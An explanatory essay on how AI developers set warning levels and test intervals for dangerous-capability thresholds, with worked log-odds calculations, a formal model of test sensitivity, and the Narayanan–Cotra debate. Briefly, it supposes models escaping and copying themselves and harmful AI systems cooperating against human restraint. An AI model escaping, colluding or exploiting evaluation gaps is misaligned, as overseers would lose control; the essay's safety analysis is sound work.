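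The question had become unclear because OpenAI had changed its categories, and Binksmith and colleagues expected in May 2025 that nobody would be able to settle it. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Even after both companies had acted, Forecasting AI Futures listed odds of 65% that OpenAI would report a High model by the end of 2025 and 37% that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system. Forecasters may have doubted that precautionary decisions would count.

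Developers' warnings about a threshold are not always followed soon afterwards by a declaration that a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to clearly rule out CBRN-4, its next threshold for biological and similar weapons, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the remaining thresholds, and reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 5 system card. The warning was about uncertainty, so these decisions do not prove it wrong, but as a forecast of an imminent crossing it would have been at least eight months too early.

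Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 had also roughly reached the scores below which the company could easily rule this ability out. Anthropic then asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the job. The company decided the model had not crossed the threshold, but said future evaluations might have to rely more on expert judgment.

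## Setting warning levels and test intervals from a trend

When OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2025 that they could no longer rule out a danger, they needed working safeguards at once. Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer has to start building them while its models' test results are still well below the threshold. How far below depends on how fast the results are rising, how often the developer tests and how long the safeguards take to build.

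### How the early policies left room for a warning

Anthropic (2023) set its threshold for autonomous abilities at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. It also counted a model as past a threshold if further training and better tools could get it there for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that gave dangerous weapons information "too unreliably to be useful in practice" stayed at the lower safety level, so the company treated occasional success as an early sign. It promised to look for such signs during training and to pause before a model's abilities exceeded what its security measures could handle.

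At a 2023 summit in the UK, Anthropic said it ran these tests at regular intervals of compute. Developers who space tests this way usually count *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer triples its compute, and better algorithms make each unit three times as productive, effective compute rises ninefold. With this schedule, unlike a calendar, a developer that suddenly spends more automatically tests more often.

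Nick Joseph told Wiblin in 2024 that Anthropic deliberately set its warning tests far short of the real dangers. One test was to add an exploitable flaw to popular open-source software, and another was to steal an access key from a mock-up of Anthropic's service. He said it "would be really scary" if only a week of training separated a model that passed such tests from a dangerous one.

By a rough calculation, that gap would be small. Suppose that log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, that tenfold more compute takes a model from 1% to 10%, and that a 90-day training run ends exactly at a threshold of 50%. A week before the end, the model would succeed in about 48% of attempts. If the developer tested after every fourfold increase in compute, it would have to set the warning level at about 19% to be sure of an alarm before the model passed 50%.

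Joseph also said that the people who build the safeguards have to finish them by the time a model reaches a certain ability, rather than by a set date. Every week, someone from a safety team asked him when the next level would arrive.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's warning tests. OpenAI's High level can act as an early warning of its Critical level, as it did for hacking.

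### What the policies require in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the promise to pause back to the first version. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

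Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep at least its current protections against helping novices make biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

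The rewrite also makes the policy harder to use for forecasting. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, and it publishes its own reasoning in regular Risk Reports. An outsider could at least compare a trend in success rates with the 50% in the 2023 policy, but a standard based on the strength of an argument provides no number to compare it with.

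One of the new thresholds is based on the rate of progress in AI research. Anthropic will consider this research to have accelerated dramatically if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the threshold. According to the policy, earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible here, but it does not set any.

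In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and he identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. The old promise also had an exception, as Wiblin pointed out in 2024, for a company that competitors were leaving behind. Joseph called this exception a last resort. Since April 2026, the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Such reviews give outsiders some check on the company's judgment, but they don't replace a test result that triggers action automatically.

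The safeguards that OpenAI requires still depend on whether a model reaches High or Critical.

### Calculating a warning level

Suppose a success rate has risen from 1% to 10% in six months, and its log-odds keep rising at the same 0.40 a month. The threshold is 50%, where the log-odds are zero. The developer tests every two months and needs three months to build its safeguards.

In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after a test. The developer finds out two months later and finishes the safeguards three months after that. The warning level must therefore lie five months below the threshold:

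log-odds at the warning level = 0 − 0.40 × (2 + 3) = −2.0

The warning level is therefore a success rate of about 12%. If progress becomes twice as fast, the log-odds rise by 4.0 in five months, and the warning level must drop to about 1.8%.

A developer that kept its warning level at 12% when progress doubled in speed could finish its safeguards two and a half months late. By then, the model would succeed in 88% of attempts.

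The same formula shows how much the developer can gain by changing its schedule.

| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Warning level | Warning level at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 17% | 3.9% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 12% | 1.8% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 2 months | None (already built) | 31% | 17% |
| 2 months | 12 months | 0.4% | 0.001% |

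Building the safeguards in advance helps more than testing twice as often. It also makes the plan less sensitive to a change in the speed of progress, because the forecast has to hold for less time.

The warning level also depends on the danger threshold. If attackers can easily retry, the danger may begin at a success rate of 10%, and the original test schedule then needs a warning level of 1.5%.

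The calculation assumes logistic growth. The other two curves that pass through 1% and 10% six months apart have different success rates five months before the threshold.

| Speed of progress | Exponential | Logistic | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7% | 12% | 29% |
| Doubled | 1.1% | 1.8% | 11% |

A developer that doesn't know which curve applies should use the lowest level in the row. If growth turns out to be slower, the downside is that safeguards are ready before anyone needs them.

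All of these levels are true success rates, which tests can only estimate. If the developer acts on at least 12 successes in 100 attempts, a model with a true rate of 12% has only a 55% chance of setting off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to seven successes raises that chance to 96%. It would also cause some early alarms, since a model with a true rate of 5% would reach seven successes 23% of the time, but that model is less than two and a half months from the 12% level.

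At a warning level of 1.8%, 100 attempts are too few, because a model with exactly that success rate would fail all of them 16% of the time.

### Why a sudden jump defeats the calculation

Suppose one model succeeds in 1% of attempts and its successor, tested two months later, succeeds in 60%. With a warning level of 12%, or even 1.8%, the developer learns from a single test that the model has passed both the warning level and the danger threshold, which leaves no time to build anything before the crossing.

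A lower warning level would catch this jump, but only because the older model sometimes succeeded. If the older model had lacked a skill the task requires, its success rate would have been zero, and it would not have triggered a warning at any level above zero. Testing more often helps only if there are intermediate models or checkpoints that partly have the ability.

Some jumps require no new model. In her interview with Filan, Barnes distinguished a buffer for the next large training run from a buffer for what people later discover they can do with a finished model, and developers need both. A better harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 by 3.7. Adding that to the 2.0 in the example lowers the warning level from 12% to 0.3%.

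### A formal model of testing

Weak tests can delay the alarm even without a jump in capability. Bova and colleagues use their detection formula to show how the delay depends on the tests' sensitivity, the rate at which they detect dangers. The calculation assumes that evaluators can rank all dangers on a single scale of severity.

In their examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become one unit more dangerous each time step. The next table gives the sensitivities that match their results. The lag is the average delay before the tests reveal a crossing, excluding crossings they never reveal.

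| Sensitivity up to severity 6 | Sensitivity above 6 | Chance of never noticing | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

In the last row, a model that goes from the threshold at 5 to the top of the scale passes through one unit with a sensitivity of 0.5 and four units with a sensitivity of 0.1. The chance that no test has detected the crossing by then is exp(−(0.5 + 0.4)), or 41%. The lag looks shorter than in the second row only because it leaves out these missed crossings.

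Weak tests further above the threshold are therefore acceptable only if the company has strong tests just past it. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, whether the company's other tests are strong or mediocre.

Bova and colleagues use the model to ask how evaluators should divide a limited budget. If evaluators test only for dangers close to what current models can do, they follow the trend well at first but fall further behind if progress speeds up. If they test only at a distant threshold, they detect nothing until models reach it, so they have no trend for calculating a warning level. Bova and colleagues recommend doing both kinds of testing and starting early, because a late start requires more work in less time.

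They also suggest writing down, before a new test, what results to expect if current estimates of danger are right and what to expect if they are too low. They propose that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if models are approaching the threshold and earlier tests have repeatedly underestimated them. Smaller steps would leave less room for a jump between tests.

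The advice is sensible, but it depends more on the structure of the mathematical model than on data. Bova and colleagues considered applying it to published tests by METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, but found it hard to infer how sensitive those tests were. They expect their assumptions not to hold in practice. The assumption of a single scale of severity is especially doubtful, since an AI model may be excellent at hacking and useless in a laboratory. They also warn that competition may shrink testing budgets just as AI models become more dangerous.

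### How large a jump to plan for

If a developer knew how large jumps tend to be, it could set its warning level with a margin for them. The forum post *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* estimates the size of the best-known jump, the invention of the transformer. It takes Epoch AI's estimate that transformers need 10 to 50 times less compute for the same work and converts this into 9 to 15 months of ordinary progress.

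In the worked example, 9 to 15 months of progress would add 3.6 to 6.0 to the log-odds. If that happened all at once, a model with a 1% success rate would go to between 27% and 80%. To allow for such a jump and still leave five months before the threshold, the warning level would have to be between 0.4% and 0.03%. A tester would need roughly 800 to 9,000 failures in a row to show that a model was below that level, which is feasible for a short programming task but hardly for one that takes hours.

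The jump was not that sudden, though. The post points out that two years passed between the paper that introduced transformers and the release of GPT-2, a large model that used them. If 9 to 15 extra months of progress arrive evenly over two years, progress is only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as usual, and a warning level of roughly 4% to 6% is enough. So when setting a warning level, how quickly developers adopt a breakthrough matters at least as much as its size.

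The conversion into months is shaky. The post estimates that effective compute grows threefold a year and attributes a third of AI progress to better algorithms. Its result of 9 to 15 months follows if algorithms alone produce the threefold growth. If threefold is the total growth from all sources, as the wording suggests, a 10-fold to 50-fold gain equals 25 to 43 months of progress. The post also expresses doubt about its result and says that transformers probably mattered more than this.

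A breakthrough in a single field can be much larger. By the post's estimate, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was worth at least five years of progress in that field, and perhaps decades. In the example, five years would add 24 to the log-odds, and a warning level low enough to allow for that would be too low for any test to measure. The post gives a rough guess of less than 5% a year for the chance of such a leap in any field, such as hacking, where researchers are trying hard and can check results automatically.

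The post's conclusion that a dangerous jump is unlikely is less well supported now. It assumes that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only with a time horizon of about 2,000 hours. Models had reached two hours when the post appeared, about ten doublings short of that. By March 2026 they had reached at least 16 hours, which leaves about seven. A commenter also argued that a coordinated attack on critical infrastructure may not include any single task that takes 2,000 hours.

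A margin of at least about a year of normal progress therefore seems reasonable for general improvements. For a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, a developer's only option is to have the safeguards ready beforehand.

### Whether scores measure danger

A warning level is useful only if the score is related to the danger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures how much more capable one model is than another. A higher score usually means a better model, but a ten-point increase can reflect a trivial or an enormous gain in real ability. For example, an autopilot that works 90% of the time is useless, so only gains in the last fraction of a percent matter, but a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

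Log-odds do not solve this problem. Lewis thinks even a perfectly designed set of questions would measure only a model's odds of answering such questions, and those odds could rise with the underlying ability along almost any curve. He also suspects that part of the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024 came from newer tests that separate models more sharply. A developer that switched to such a test would measure a faster rise in log-odds from the same models and would set its warning level too low.

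The calculation needs less than Lewis demands, however. It predicts when the score on one test will reach 50%, so the steps in between do not have to represent equal amounts of danger. The developer has to keep the test fixed and choose a threshold score that models will reach before they become dangerous. That choice only requires that higher scores go with greater ability, which Lewis mostly accepts. His argument still applies fully to the choice of the threshold score, because no trend can show where on the scale the danger begins.

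Barnes proposed ways to make that choice without a perfect scale. Evaluators can build the hardest test they are confident a model will pass before it becomes dangerous, and replace it with a harder one as their understanding improves. They can also give the model hints, divide the task into parts or allow it a very large amount of computing time. The buffer is then the gap between succeeding with this help and succeeding without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments with hints suggest that developers could estimate this gap in compute, at least for mathematics problems. These methods tie the warning to the dangerous task, but they cannot guarantee a particular number of months' warning.

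### Whether to rely on warnings at all

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a more basic objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. He argues that many safety measures make the world more fragile because they try to keep a dangerous situation from ever arising. If they fail, people face the full problem without having practised on smaller versions of it. He would rather assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build up defences as models improve.

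This is a serious problem for a plan with a single warning level. In the example, one missed alarm can leave a model that succeeds half the time with no new safeguards. A developer can limit the damage by adding safeguards in stages, say at 1%, 5% and 20%, so that one missed test delays only some of them.

Cotra replied that Narayanan was assuming that defenders will keep up with attackers if they practise on weaker models first, and that there will be a clear sign in time if he is wrong. She doubted the first assumption partly because powerful AI systems with harmful aims might cooperate, in which case people could not count on some systems to restrain others. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both, and said that if no early sign appeared, the most likely reason would be too little measurement of the right kind.

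His approach also depends on measuring trends. Cotra asked what he would do if the first trial of its kind showed that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching. He preferred to improve screening of the materials needed to make a virus rather than pause AI development, but he accepted that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong enough and the pause would keep the ability from attackers.

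Resilience is the better protection against a jump, because defences such as screening work whenever and however an ability appears. But they can take longer to build than a company's own safeguards. If better screening took a year, the warning level in the worked example would have to be 0.4%. At that rate, a model has a two-thirds chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. Governments that wait for a visible trend before they start building defences would probably finish too late.
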